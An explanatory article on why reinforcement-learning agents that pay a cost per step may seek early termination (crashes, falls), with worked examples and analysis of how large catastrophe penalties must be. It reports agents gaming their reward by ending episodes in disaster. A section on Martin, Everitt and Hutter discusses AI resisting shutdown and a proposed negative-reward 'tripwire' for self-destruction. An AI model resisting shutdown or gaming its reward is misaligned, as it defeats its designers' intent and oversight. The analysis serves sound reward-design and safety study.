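# Termination-seeking agents when every step has a cost

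## Episodes, step costs and what an ending is worth

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, with training shifting its behaviour towards whatever earns a high numerical score. Termination-seeking is one way this goes wrong. A program that loses points for every moment it spends on a task can score higher by ending the task early, even if the quickest ending is a crash, a fall or some other disaster that its designer meant to rule out. Simple arithmetic explains the problem, but it depends on a few definitions and one bookkeeping convention.

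### The parts of a task

As an example, suppose a robot carries a box along a loading dock. Its control program is the agent, the system that chooses actions. At each time step, the agent reads the current state (where the robot is and what surrounds it) and picks a direction. The policy is the rule it uses to pick, and training changes that rule. After every step, the agent receives a reward, a single positive or negative number. The return is the sum of the rewards in a run, and training aims to find a policy with the highest possible average return.

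Many designers shrink later rewards before adding them up. They multiply each reward by the discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for each step into the future. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 that arrives on the sixtieth step counts for about 5.5 at the start. The robot on the dock has γ = 1, so its rewards don't shrink and can simply be added.

An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state to an ending. It terminates when the robot reaches a terminal state, such as delivering the box or going over the edge of the dock. It can also be truncated, meaning that the trainer stops it from outside the task, for example at a 200-step limit while the robot is still moving.

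*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) describes a widely used software library for defining such tasks, which reports the two endings as separate signals. The paper illustrates the difference with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish line is a terminal state, a car that is about to crash just beyond it loses nothing, because the crash never happens. If the finish is only a truncation, the agent has to drive as though the race continued, so it will take the last corner more carefully.

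This matters because most learning algorithms work with values, where the value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onwards. After a terminal state the value is zero, but after a truncation the algorithm should use an estimate of the return that would have followed. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls it a common mistake to treat a time limit as a real ending, since the learner then ignores all reward after the limit. When every step has a cost, this mistake makes the learner overestimate the value of the last states before the limit. *rl-triton* (2026), a set of fast routines for this part of the calculation, still follows the rule, using zero after termination and a supplied continuation value after truncation.

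### Why designers charge for steps and stop at failures

Suppose a robot receives 10 points for delivering a box and nothing for anything else. With γ = 1, it scores 10 whether it drives straight to the goal or wanders for an hour first, so training does not favour the direct route. A step cost, which is a negative reward at every step, makes the direct route score higher. At 1 point per step, a detour of 100 steps loses 100 points. Discounting also favours speed, since an earlier reward shrinks less, but a step cost does so more directly, and the designer can see its size in the score. Penalties for things other than time, such as energy use or a passenger's discomfort, work the same way if they are negative at every step.

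The first reason to end an episode at a failure is practical. *DeepMimic* (2018) trained simulated characters to copy reference motions such as walks, kicks and backflips, and ended an episode whenever certain parts of the body, such as the torso or head, touched the ground. A fallen character can rarely get back to the motion it was copying. Without the early stop, the data from the first stages of training would consist mostly of characters struggling on the ground, and the neural network would use much of its capacity to model those states. Standard benchmark tasks for simulated movement also end episodes at failures, and Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019) note in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* that this typically speeds up training a great deal.

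The other motive is to mark the failure as bad. *DeepMimic* gives a fallen character zero reward for the remainder of the episode and presents this as a further way to discourage falling. It works in that setup because the imitation reward is a weighted average of terms between 0 and 1, so a character on its feet collects a positive reward at every step and loses all later rewards if it falls.

How much an ending takes away is something one can write down. Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, taught a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast, with a reward for speed and a stated penalty for hitting the wall. After a collision a second controller freed the car, usually within a few seconds, and driving resumed. The conventional learning rule nevertheless treats the collision as a terminal state and so throws away everything the car would have earned after its recovery. Honda and colleagues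 call the loss a "hidden collision penalty", because it acts as a charge that appears nowhere in the reward function. Seen from an earlier moment, it comes to the average of

γ^(steps to the collision + steps to recover) × (value of the state after recovery).

The hidden penalty for crashing is larger when recovery would be quick, because the driving the agent loses would have begun sooner. But ending the episode at a crash penalizes the agent only if the future it cuts off has positive value, as it does for a car that earns points by moving. If that value is negative, as it is in a long task with high step costs, the same rule rewards the agent for crashing.

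### Nothing counts as zero

The agent receives no rewards after a terminal state, so ending the episode adds zero to the sum of rewards from then on. Termination-seeking arises because zero is better than a negative total, so an agent that expects a negative total from continuing does better by ending the episode.

The zero is a notational convenience. Some tasks end and others run indefinitely, and theorists want one formula for both. So they model an ending as an absorbing state, which is never left and gives a reward of zero at every step. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes the convention this way, as do Towers and colleagues. The added zeros leave a finished episode's return unchanged, and no one has to decide what an ending is really worth.

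A designer can still penalize the ending itself. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), which deals with treatments that lead unavoidably to a bad outcome, notes that terminal states have a value of zero by definition, but the transition into one may have its own reward. A catastrophe penalty, written P, applies to that transition. The agent receives it once, when it enters the forbidden state, and receives no penalties after that.

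In a learning algorithm the convention takes up a single line. The program scores the step it has just taken as

target = r + γ × (1 − d) × V(next state),

where r is the reward for the step, V is the current estimate of a state's value, and d is 1 if the next state is terminal and 0 if it is not. When d is 1 the last term vanishes. If the term was going to be positive, the agent loses by that. If it was going to be negative, the agent gains.

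Two test tasks in *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, differ only in the sign of the reward. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. It should keep moving in the task where every reward is +1, and leave in the task where every reward is −1. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards ending episodes early does well on the second task and badly on the first, so a good score on only one of them is weak evidence that the algorithm works. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this "termination bias" and warns that the agent may end the episode without completing the task if that is faster.

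Subtracting a constant from every reward does not change how policies rank when episodes have a fixed length, because every policy loses the same total. When the agent's own actions determine how long an episode lasts, the subtraction penalises longer episodes, because the reward after the ending stays at zero. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that, for an idealised agent that knows its environment perfectly, death is the worst available outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best when the range is shifted to between −1 and 0.

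### The robot and the ledge

Back on the loading dock, the robot pays 1 point per step. The goal is 60 steps away and worth 10. The edge of the dock is 2 steps away, and going over it costs the penalty P and ends the episode. The two returns are:

- finishing: 60 × (−1) + 10 = −50
- falling: 2 × (−1) − P = −2 − P

Suppose the designer sets P, the penalty for falling, at 20. This is too small, even though it is twice the reward for a delivery and twenty times the cost of a step. Falling scores −22 and finishing scores −50, so falling scores 28 points higher. Standing still doesn't help, because the robot still loses 1 point per step. In this case, finishing scores higher than falling only if P is above 48.

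A learning algorithm arrives at the same figures by working backwards from the endings. A position one step from the goal is worth −1 + 10 = 9, a position two steps away is worth 8, and each further step lowers the value by one. The value is zero ten steps from the goal and −50 at the starting position, sixty steps away. Stepping over the edge is worth −1 − 20 = −21, so the starting position, one step further back, is worth −22 to a robot heading that way. Because −22 is higher than −50, the robot heads for the ledge.

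The agent only compares two totals, and neither includes a term for death, damage or relief. It needs no wish to die and no concept of what comes after the ending. Martin and colleagues make this point formally. They consider an agent whose model leaves some probability that no further observation will arrive, and prove that it assigns each policy the same value as if death were a state with zero reward forever, even though that zero appears nowhere explicitly in the model.

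The trap disappears if a fall sends the agent back to the start instead of ending the episode. Textbooks have long used a similar-looking exercise, and the Farama Foundation's *Cliff Walking* documents a standard version. An agent crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns from one bottom corner to the other, with a cliff along the edge between them. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping into the cliff. The Farama Foundation explains in an older edition that a fall returns the agent to the start and only reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent gains nothing by falling. The same rule would remove the robot's incentive to fall. It would lose 22 points and still have the whole 60-step journey to do, for a total of −72 instead of −50. (The agent in *Cliff Walking* would have no reason to fall even if falling ended the episode, because the shortest safe route takes 13 steps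 and so loses only 13 points.) The robot on the dock does better by falling because its route is long, the penalty for falling is modest by comparison, and the fall ends the episode.

Whether a real agent learns the policy that scores best is a separate question, and there are several kinds of evidence on it. Proofs such as those of Martin and colleagues show what a perfect maximiser would do under stated assumptions, but not what an ordinary training run will produce. The dock example gives some reason to expect the same result from training, since a robot that starts by moving at random will find a ledge 2 steps away long before it finds a goal 60 steps away. Controlled experiments test this directly. Hämäläinen and colleagues, for instance, could switch early termination on and off for a simulated pendulum and leave everything else unchanged. This is about as clear as evidence on cause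 gets, though it comes from a very simple environment. An audit of published reward functions can show whether competent people write rewards with this flaw, but not whether any agent exploited it. Reports of agents that died, crashed or quit show the behaviour in systems that people built for other purposes. They are the weakest guide to how common it is, because people pass on the striking failures and seldom rerun the training with a different penalty to check that the step cost was responsible.

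## Theory: when ending the episode early is the best policy

### The general condition

The loading dock comparison works for any task and from any state. It compares the value of the best safe continuation with the value of the quickest ending. The best safe continuation is worth the highest average return that any policy can get from that state without ever reaching the catastrophe. The value of the quickest ending includes both the steps it takes to reach the catastrophe and the penalty for entering it. If the safe continuation has the lower value, the best policy is not a safe one.

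With γ = 1 and the same cost at every step, this takes one line of algebra. Let c be the step cost, n the number of steps to the goal, G the reward for reaching it, and k the number of steps to the catastrophe. Finishing is worth G − nc and the early ending is worth −kc − P, so the early ending scores higher when

(n − k) × c > P + G.

The left side is what the agent saves by stopping early, and the right side is the penalty plus the goal reward it gives up. On the dock, the robot saves 58 points and loses 20 + 10 = 30, so it gains 28 points by falling.

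Whether ending the episode early is best can depend on the state. Suppose the ledge runs beside the whole route and is always 2 steps away. Falling is then worth −22 from anywhere on the route, while delivering from m steps away is worth 10 − m, so falling is better only when more than 32 steps remain. A designer who tested the robot only on 30-step routes would see it deliver every box, but the same reward function would make falling the better choice at the start of a 40-step route.

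### Only the rewards still to come matter

The condition can hold even when some rewards are positive. Suppose the robot receives 100 points for picking up the box at the start. A delivery now has a return of 50 and a fall has a return of 78. Both returns are positive, but falling is still better by 28 points because the robot keeps the 100 either way. A designer who checks only whether episodes score above zero will miss this.

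A reward further along the route can help, but only until the robot has collected it. Put a checkpoint worth 30 points at the tenth step. Delivering from the start is now worth −20, slightly better than the −22 for falling at once. But if the ledge runs beside the whole route, the robot can do better than either by driving to the checkpoint, taking the 30 points and then going over the edge, for a total of −10 + 30 − 2 − 20 = −2. (This is also a case in which the quickest ending is not the best one. The two coincide when there is nothing worth collecting on the way.)

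A reward at the goal doesn't have this weakness, since the robot has to finish to get it. On the original dock, finishing beats falling once the goal is worth more than 38 points, even with the penalty still at 20. The reward needed depends on the task. A 100-step route needs more than 78 points. If half of all deliveries fail at the last step and end the run with nothing, the 60-step route needs more than 76, because the robot gets only half the reward on average.

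Discounting also raises the minimum goal reward, from 38 points to about 42.5 with γ = 0.99. The goal reward loses almost half its weight over 60 steps, while the penalty for a fall 2 steps away loses hardly any. The later step costs also shrink, which favors finishing, but not enough to offset the loss in the goal reward. Gao (2021), in the university lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, explains that a discount factor of 0.9 can represent a 10% chance, at each step, of not reaching the next state. Under this interpretation, the episode may end before the agent reaches a distant goal.

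### Adding a constant to every reward

It seems natural to assume that only the differences between rewards matter, so that a designer could add 2 to all of them without changing anything important. In a task that never ends, this is true. Adding b to every reward adds

b + γb + γ²b + … = b / (1 − γ)

to the return, whatever the agent does. With b = 2 and γ = 0.99, every policy gains exactly 200 points and the best one stays the best. *Optimal value function of shifted rewards* (2020) uses the same geometric series, and directs readers to the difference between tasks that end and tasks that go on indefinitely.

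Fixed-length episodes are the other case in which adding a constant to every reward is harmless. The Technical University of Munich's *Machine Learning Worksheet 6* includes an exercise about a world with rewards of +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for running into the edge and zero otherwise. Students have to work out whether the signs of these rewards matter or only the intervals between them. They prove that, in an episode of length τ, adding C to every reward raises the value of every state at time t by (τ − t) × C, because τ − t rewards are still to come. The proof works because τ is the same whatever the agent does.

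On the dock, the robot's choices determine how long the episode lasts. With γ = 1, adding b to every step gives a policy that lasts T steps an extra b × T points, so a positive b rewards taking longer. The table shows the effect of changing the reward per step while keeping the penalty at 20 and the goal reward at 10.

| Reward per step | Deliver in 60 steps | Fall in 2 steps | Stand still for 200 steps | Best of the three |
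|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −50 | −22 | −200 | Fall |
| −0.4 | −14 | −20.8 | −80 | Deliver |
| +1 | 70 | −18 | 200 | Stand still |

The last row is the original task with 2 added to every step. The robot no longer has any reason to fall, but it now stalls instead of delivering the box, because each step of waiting adds a point and the goal will still be there afterwards. If the run stops at 200 steps and the robot can see the clock, its best plan is to wait for 140 steps and then drive, arriving on the final step with 210 points. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, waiting for ever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 points, whereas a robot next to the goal gets only 11 for stepping onto it. The goal would have to be worth more than 99 for delivery to be the better choice. Designers sometimes add a survival bonus to prevent early endings, but a bonus larger than the step cost causes this same stalling.

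The robot behaves as intended when its step cost is above zero, so that dawdling loses points, and below 30/58, or about 0.52, so that falling doesn't improve its score. This range narrows as the route gets longer.

Adding a constant to the rewards is harmless elsewhere but causes harm here because the rewards after an ending remain zero. If the fallen robot also received 2 points per step forever, as did the robot that had delivered its box, every policy would again gain b / (1 − γ) and the robot would go back to preferring the ledge. Doubling every reward, including the penalty and the goal reward, avoids this problem. The zeros after an ending remain zero, so every return doubles and the order of the policies stays the same.

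### The 4×3 grid world

Many students first meet this effect in a small grid world from *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The grid has four columns and three rows, and a wall fills one square. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner. The top-right square is an exit worth +1, and the square directly below it is an exit worth −1. Every other square has the same reward, normally −0.04, and γ is 1. The agent moves in the direction it intended with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If it hits a wall, it stays where it is.

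If moves never failed, the condition above would determine which exit the agent should take. From the start, the +1 exit is 5 moves away and the −1 exit is 4. Taking the −1 exit incurs a penalty of 1 and gives up a reward of 1, so the agent should take it when (5 − 4) × c > 2, which means a step cost above 2. From the bottom-right corner, just below the −1 exit, the +1 exit is 4 moves away and the −1 exit is 1, so the −1 exit is better when the step cost is above 2/3.

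With slips, the agent has to average over all the places it might end up. The tool for this is the Bellman equation, which gives the value of a state as

U(s) = R(s) + γ × (the highest average value of the next state that any action can achieve).

Each square has one such equation, and a computer can solve them together by starting with rough values and updating them until they barely change. Russell and Norvig then vary R(s), the reward in the ordinary squares, while leaving the exits at +1 and −1. This is the same as adding a constant to the reward for every step on the dock.

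When R(s) is between −0.0221 and 0, the agent takes no risk at all. In the square beside the −1 exit it pushes against the wall, over and over if need be, because from there a slip can't carry it into the exit. At −0.04 it accepts a little risk in that square, but still takes the long way round from the one below. Between −0.4278 and −0.0850 it takes the shortest route to the +1 exit and accepts that it may slip into the other one. At −1.6284 or below, it heads for the nearest exit, even if that exit is worth −1. And if R(s) is positive it avoids both exits and collects points for ever, like the stalled robot. (The chapter mentions six further policies, for the ranges in between.)

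As the step cost rises, the agent stops going out of its way to avoid the bad exit well before it starts aiming for it. A designer who sees more accidents after raising the step cost may be seeing an early stage of the same problem, even though the agent is still trying to reach the goal.

The threshold is 1.6284, lower than the threshold of 2 for reliable moves, mainly because slips make every trip longer on average. The University of Waterloo's *Markov Decision Process*, lecture notes that reproduce the example, shows the best policy for step rewards below −1.6284 with an arrow from the square beside the bad exit straight into it. Gao's notes, from the same course, give the same range but point that arrow towards the +1 exit, because it is better on average although it is further away. Solving the equations by hand shows that the best action in that square changes at about −1.65, so Gao's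 arrow is right between −1.6284 and about −1.65, and the other is right for lower rewards. At a step cost of 2, heading for the −1 exit from that square is worth about −3.57, and heading for the +1 exit about −3.90. In both sets of notes, an agent in this range goes from the starting square along the bottom row and into the −1 exit.

Another version of the grid shows that some changes to the rewards don't affect the best policy. Hahsler's *MDP*, a worked implementation in code, attaches rewards to moves instead of squares, so the move into an exit earns +1 or −1 without the 0.04 step penalty. The starting square's value is 0.745, compared with 0.705 in the textbook. The other squares differ by the same 0.04, and the best policy is identical. Every run that reaches an exit has exactly one last step, so removing the penalty for that step adds the same amount to each run's total. Removing it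 from every step would have favoured longer runs.

### Death and reward in Martin, Everitt and Hutter

In the grid and dock tasks, a designer has marked certain states as endings. Martin and colleagues studied a much more general agent, one that has no list of terminal states and perhaps no concept of an ending. They started with AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any computable environment. No real computer could run AIXI, but theorists can use it to prove things about highly capable agents without knowing how to build them.

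After each action, the agent's environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The agent's policy needs this percept to choose the next action. Death, in this setting, means that no percept arrives, so the agent can't act again.

A model of the environment assigns a probability to each possible next percept, and these probabilities ordinarily add up to 1. In AIXI's models they may add up to less, because some of the programs it considers may run forever without producing another percept, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall, which earlier work treated as a mathematical nuisance, as the probability of death. If a model gives one percept a probability of 0.7 and another 0.2, with no others possible, the agent has a 0.1 chance of dying on that turn.

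Their Theorem 5 shows that an environment whose probabilities sum to less than 1 gives every policy the same value as one with an absorbing state of zero reward. The second environment is the first with an added "death percept", which has zero reward and repeats forever once it has appeared. It is assigned exactly the missing probability, so the probabilities in the new environment sum to 1. Histories without the death percept have the same probabilities and rewards in both environments, so they contribute equally to a policy's value. Histories with it exist only in the second environment, and everything after the death adds zero.

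The next two results are about AIμ, an agent that knows the true environment from the start and always chooses the action with the highest value. Both use the lemma that an action leading to certain death has a value of zero, because no percept follows it.

Theorem 7 applies when rewards are bounded and never negative. The proof assumes that at least one available action has a nonzero value, since otherwise all actions would be equally good. Because no reward is negative, that value must be positive. An action that leads to certain death has a value of zero, so AIμ will not take it.

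Theorem 8 covers rewards that are bounded and always negative. Any action that might keep the agent alive then has a negative value, while an action certain to kill it has a value of zero. If a fatal action is available, AIμ takes it immediately.

These theorems cover only certain and immediate death, so under Theorem 7 an agent may still choose an action with a small chance of survival if the reward is large enough. They also leave out mixed rewards, which most real tasks have and which the general condition covers. In Theorem 8, no percept arrives after death, so the agent receives no penalty for dying and doesn't even incur the final step's cost. To penalize death, a designer has to add an explicit death state to the model and choose its reward, as Martin and colleagues point out. Theorem 8 is in effect the dock example with the ledge one move away and P set to zero. The interesting question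 for a designer is how far P has to rise.

The incentive to end the episode early also doesn't depend on the line of code that sets an ended episode's value to zero. AIμ has no such line, and it seeks death when rewards are negative because death stops them.

### What the authors propose for safety

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a "tripwire" for very capable AI. People who worry about such AI often fear that it will resist being switched off, since an agent that expects more reward has a reason to keep running. If the sign of the rewards determines whether an agent avoids death or seeks it, designers could control self-preservation by choosing the reward range. An agent given negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself further. Unlike other tripwire proposals, this one doesn't rely on a rule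 that a clever agent might find a way round.

They also say that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge. This seems to be the main difficulty, because the agent takes whichever ending scores best, and the theorems don't guarantee that its designers would choose the same one. A robot with a harmless off switch 10 steps away and a ledge 2 steps away will go over the ledge, unless the penalty for falling is greater than the penalty for 8 more steps.

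### From ideal agents to trained ones

Martin and colleagues are cautious about applying this to trained agents. They call it naive to expect every agent to fit their sketch, because the agents they study are incomputable and real agents may differ in ways the analysis leaves out.

Learning can matter because AIXI, unlike AIμ, has to work out from experience what kind of world it is in. Suppose the world is dangerous, and AIXI also considers a version that is identical except that nothing can kill the agent. By Theorem 10, its belief in the dangerous version relative to the harmless one never rises, and it falls whenever the agent survives a risk. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the dangerous version, and it can't learn from that. By Theorem 11, its estimate of the chance of dying on the course of action it takes shrinks towards zero, however dangerous the world is. It may still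 believe that some other action would kill it. In an example with a cliff, an agent that always takes the safe action never gets false reassurance from surviving a risk, so it can go on believing that the cliff might be fatal.

An agent like this with negative rewards would come to underrate the exits it had tried without success. This obstacle largely disappears in ordinary training, because a robot in a simulator has thousands of episodes instead of AIXI's one life. The learning algorithm uses the data from each fall to update the policy, so it can learn exactly how a fall ends and what it scores. In that respect, a trained agent is closer to AIμ, which has the correct value for death, than to AIXI.

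AIμ compares every policy exactly, whereas a trained agent adjusts its behaviour using estimates and the situations it has happened to meet. It may never come across the ledge, or it may settle into a mediocre habit such as standing still, even though falling would lose fewer points. It may also fail to find the goal. The best continuation it can manage is then worth less than the best one possible, so the learning algorithm rates falling higher relative to continuing than the theory does. On the dock with a step cost of 0.4, delivering is worth −14 and falling −20.8, so an ideal agent delivers. A beginner that has only wandered around for 200 steps, for a total of −80, will learn that falling is an improvement. If it then falls in nearly every episode, it may never find out that delivering is better still.

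## Theory: how large the catastrophe penalty must be

### The rule without discounting

A catastrophe penalty does its job when it makes the catastrophe score worse than the best safe continuation. With γ = 1 and the same cost at every step, rearranging the general condition gives the smallest penalty that does this. If each step costs c, a goal worth G is N steps away and the catastrophe is k steps away, finishing scores higher when

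P > c(N − k) − G.

For the robot on the dock, the right side is 1 × (60 − 2) − 10 = 48, as before. If the goal were only 10 steps away, the right side would be −2 and the robot would need no penalty.

The rule has to hold in every state the robot might reach, so the penalty depends on the state with the highest threshold, which may not be the start. Suppose the earlier route has a ledge all along it and a 30-point checkpoint at the tenth step. At the start, the threshold for preventing an immediate fall drops from 48 to 18, because a robot that falls at once never collects the 30 points. Just after the checkpoint, the robot already has them and the goal is 50 steps away, so the threshold is 50 − 2 − 10 = 38. A designer who calculated the threshold only at the start might choose a penalty of 25, and the robot would collect the 30 points and then go off the ledge.

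Straying off the route raises the threshold further. For a robot in a far corner of the dock, 150 steps from the goal and 1 step from the edge, the penalty must exceed 139. A penalty equal to the remaining cost would adjust to each state, but a fixed P must be large enough for the worst one. States with no safe continuation don't affect the threshold, because no penalty can prevent a robot that is already toppling from falling.

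### Deliberate falls and risky shortcuts

A penalty of 50 stops the robot from falling on purpose, but it may not stop the robot from taking risks. Suppose the safe route takes 60 steps and a shortcut along the edge takes 20, with a 5% chance of falling on the last step. The safe route is still worth −50. The shortcut is worth

−20 + 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × P = −10.5 − 0.05P,

so the safe route is better only if P is above 790. The robot falls on one trip in twenty, so the penalty has to be twenty times what the shortcut otherwise gains.

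Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give a general bound of this kind for tasks without discounting. It uses the gap between the highest and lowest reward, the "diameter" and the "controllability" of the task. The diameter is the longest average time that any policy takes to reach an ending, counting only policies that are sure to reach one. Controllability is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of ending safely. If the penalty is larger than

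(highest reward − lowest reward) × diameter / controllability,

and also worse than any ordinary reward, the best policy keeps the chance of an unsafe ending as low as possible. Dividing by controllability does the same work as dividing by 0.05 in the shortcut example. Read literally, though, the definition makes controllability zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, and the bound then doesn't exist. It makes sense only as a comparison between policies that differ in risk.

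The smallest example in *ROSARL* has a cost of 1 per move, a goal two moves away and an unsafe state one move away. The penalty there must exceed 2. The rule above gives a threshold of 1 because it adds the penalty to the cost of the final move, whereas *ROSARL* replaces that cost with the penalty.

The bound is safe, but it is loose because it ignores where the rewards are. Rewards on the dock run from −1 to 9 (the last step gives −1 and +10), and the diameter is at least 60. Nangue Tasse and colleagues take controllability to be 1 when moves never fail, so the bound is at least 600, compared with the 48 that the robot needs.

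### The best policy and the current policy

All of these thresholds assume that the agent can carry out the best safe continuation, but an agent early in training that hasn't found its goal can't do this. If the dock robot wanders until a 500-step limit stops it, its current behavior is worth −500. Falling is worth −2 − P, so falling is better than wandering when P is below 498.

A penalty of 100 therefore deters a competent robot from falling, but not a beginner. The competent robot scores −50 by delivering and −102 by falling. The beginner scores −500 by wandering for 500 steps, so it gains 398 points by falling instead. If a robot delivers in 60 steps on some runs and wanders for 500 on the rest, a penalty of 100 is enough only once it delivers on about 88% of runs.

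The designer could set P at 500 from the start, but very large penalties can make learning unstable, and the agent has to fall before it can learn about any penalty. Nangue Tasse and colleagues instead compute the penalty from the agent's own estimates. Their program tracks the highest and lowest state values the agent has estimated so far, and uses the difference as the penalty whenever the agent enters an unsafe state. If a beginner's estimates on the dock sank to −500, its penalty would rise to at least 500, enough to make even wandering better than falling. However, the proof covers the exact diameter and controllability, not these running estimates.

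They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without touching any hazards, where a collision ended the episode. The method failed much less often than the standard algorithms, two of which were designed to respect safety limits, but it also collected less reward. That reward came mostly from progress towards the goal, so the experiment is better evidence that the method prevents collisions than that it fixes the problem caused by step costs.

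### What discounting changes

With γ below 1, an endless step cost has a finite total, by the same sum as for a constant added to every reward:

−c / (1 − γ).

If c = 1 and γ = 0.99, continuing forever has a discounted return of −100. An agent that can stop immediately by taking a single penalty P will do so unless P is above 100. If the step into the catastrophe also carries the usual step cost, as on the dock, the total penalty is 1 + P and the threshold for P is 99.

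With discounting, a smaller penalty can protect the dock, because the distant step costs shrink much more than the nearby penalty. The competent robot's threshold falls from 48 to about 38 and the beginner's from 498 to about 98, so a penalty of 100 now deters both. An agent's expected return from wandering is never worse than −c/(1 − γ), so the designer can use a bound that doesn't depend on how well the agent has learned its task.

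That figure is only enough if the penalty arrives promptly, or if the agent goes on paying in the meantime. Consider a drone that pays 1 point per step for running its motors. If it cuts them at a great height, it falls for H steps at no cost and then hits the ground. The penalty shrinks by γ at each of those steps, so the drone compares −100 for hovering indefinitely with −γ^H × P for falling. Falling is worse only if

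P > 100 / γ^H.

The threshold is about 165 for a fall of 50 steps and about 15,200 for a fall of 500 steps. If the step cost applied throughout the fall, the costs of the two options would cancel over those H steps, and the threshold would be 100 again.

The table gives the threshold c / ((1 − γ) × γ^H) for a free fall with c = 1.

| Discount factor | Immediate catastrophe | 50 steps later | 500 steps later |
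|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1,940 | about 8 × 10²³ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 165 | 15,200 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,051 | 1,649 |

A very short-sighted agent discounts a late penalty to almost nothing, and at γ = 0.9 no usable penalty would deter it from a 500-step fall. A far-sighted agent gives the penalty more weight, but it also gives more weight to the step costs it would escape. For a 50-step fall, the required penalty is smallest at the middle of the three γ values.

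The same quantity, c/(1 − γ), determines what an agent does when it can no longer avoid failing. If it fails after n more steps of cost c, its return is

−c/(1 − γ) + γⁿ × (c/(1 − γ) − P).

When P is below c/(1 − γ), the bracket is positive, so the return is highest when n is as small as possible and the agent hurries towards the failure. When P is larger, the agent delays. With c = 1, γ = 0.99 and P = 50, failing at once gives a return of −50, and delaying failure by 100 steps gives about −82. With P = 200, the returns are −200 and about −137. Without discounting, the agent hurries however large P is, because it receives the full penalty whenever it fails and each further step lowers the return by c. Whether the agent hurries or delays matters whenever a delay would give someone time to intervene.

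### Safe Value Functions

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a large enough finite penalty exists for a wide class of tasks. The proof starts from the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure for ever. Failure is certain from every other state, though it may not be immediate. For example, a car travelling too fast to stop before a wall is outside the kernel even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

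Their main assumption is that there is a maximum time to failure, written T here: once the agent has left the kernel, no policy can put off the failure for more than T steps. They also assume that moves have predictable results and that rewards are bounded. Their Theorem 2 then states that every optimal policy is safe when the penalty is larger than

P* = [ R_doomed × (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in) / γ − V_worst ] × 1 / γ^T.

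The terms, with the symbols renamed, are as follows.

- R_doomed is the highest reward available in any state outside the kernel. The fraction after it adds up T + 1 discounted steps, so the product is a ceiling on what the agent can collect between leaving the kernel and failing.
- R_out is the highest reward for a step that lands outside the kernel, and R_in is the lowest reward for a step that lands inside it. Their difference is the most that the agent could gain on the step when it leaves. The division by γ is there because this step comes one step earlier than the rest.
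- V_worst is the value of the worst state in the kernel under the best safe policy. In a task with high step costs it is a large negative number, and subtracting it raises the threshold.
- 1/γ^T makes up for the shrinking of the penalty while the agent is on its way to failing.

As a check, take a step cost of 1 everywhere and γ = 0.99. The first term is −100 × (1 − γ^(T+1)), the second is zero, and V_worst is −100. The bracket is therefore 100 × γ^(T+1), and dividing by γ^T gives 100 × γ = 99 for any T. The result is 99 rather than 100 because the agent also incurs the step cost in the failure state. If the doomed states have no step cost, the formula gives 100/γ^(T+1), which is the drone's threshold with H = T + 1.

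The formula also works on the dock. If γ = 0.99, the fall is immediate and the starting position is the worst state, then V_worst is about −39.8 and P* is about 38.8. Comparing the two returns directly gives 38.2. The formula's result is slightly higher because it uses the best way of leaving the kernel and the worst way of staying in it, even if no single state offers both.

A large enough finite penalty P makes every step out of the kernel worth less than every step that stays in. Every path outside the kernel reaches the failure within T steps, so at least γ^T of the penalty remains after discounting. Raising P therefore lowers the value of every state outside the kernel without limit. Values inside the kernel under safe policies don't depend on P, and they are bounded below because rewards are bounded and discounted. If agents could postpone failure indefinitely, the discounted penalty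 could shrink towards zero and this argument would not hold.

Raising the penalty P beyond the threshold leaves the best safe policy optimal. Safe policies never incur P, so their returns stay the same, while the returns of unsafe policies fall.

Assuming a maximum time to failure excludes some smooth models that engineers commonly use, in which a system just outside the kernel can take arbitrarily long to fail. Massiani and colleagues reply that real systems don't behave like this. For example, a standard model of walking robots allows a fall that takes infinitely many steps, but nobody sees such a fall in practice.

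### Why designers can rarely calculate the threshold

To use the formula, a designer needs the viability kernel, the longest time to failure and the value of the worst safe state. Computing the last requires the best safe policy, which training was supposed to find. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that these inputs are often hard to obtain, and offer the formula mainly as a guide to what raises or lowers the threshold.

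One of their examples can be solved in closed form. A robot drives along a shelf, loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and gains 1 point per unit of time while falling off the near end. They work in continuous time, where a time constant replaces γ. With a time constant of 1 and a shelf that takes 5 units of time to cross, the threshold is about 4.4 if the fall lasts 1 unit and about 295 if it lasts 5. The formula gives exactly the smallest penalty that works in this example, so the steep rise doesn't come from a loose bound.

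They also computed thresholds by brute force for a simplified satellite, on a grid of 401 by 301 states with γ = 0.6. When the satellite was rewarded only for reaching its intended orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. A different reward function subtracted up to 2 points per step for high speed and thruster use. The discounted total of these deductions is at most 5 points, but the threshold was 136. The satellite can take many steps to crash or drift out of range, and each step reduces the penalty's weight by 40%, so a penalty of 136 counts for less than 4 points when it is seven steps away.

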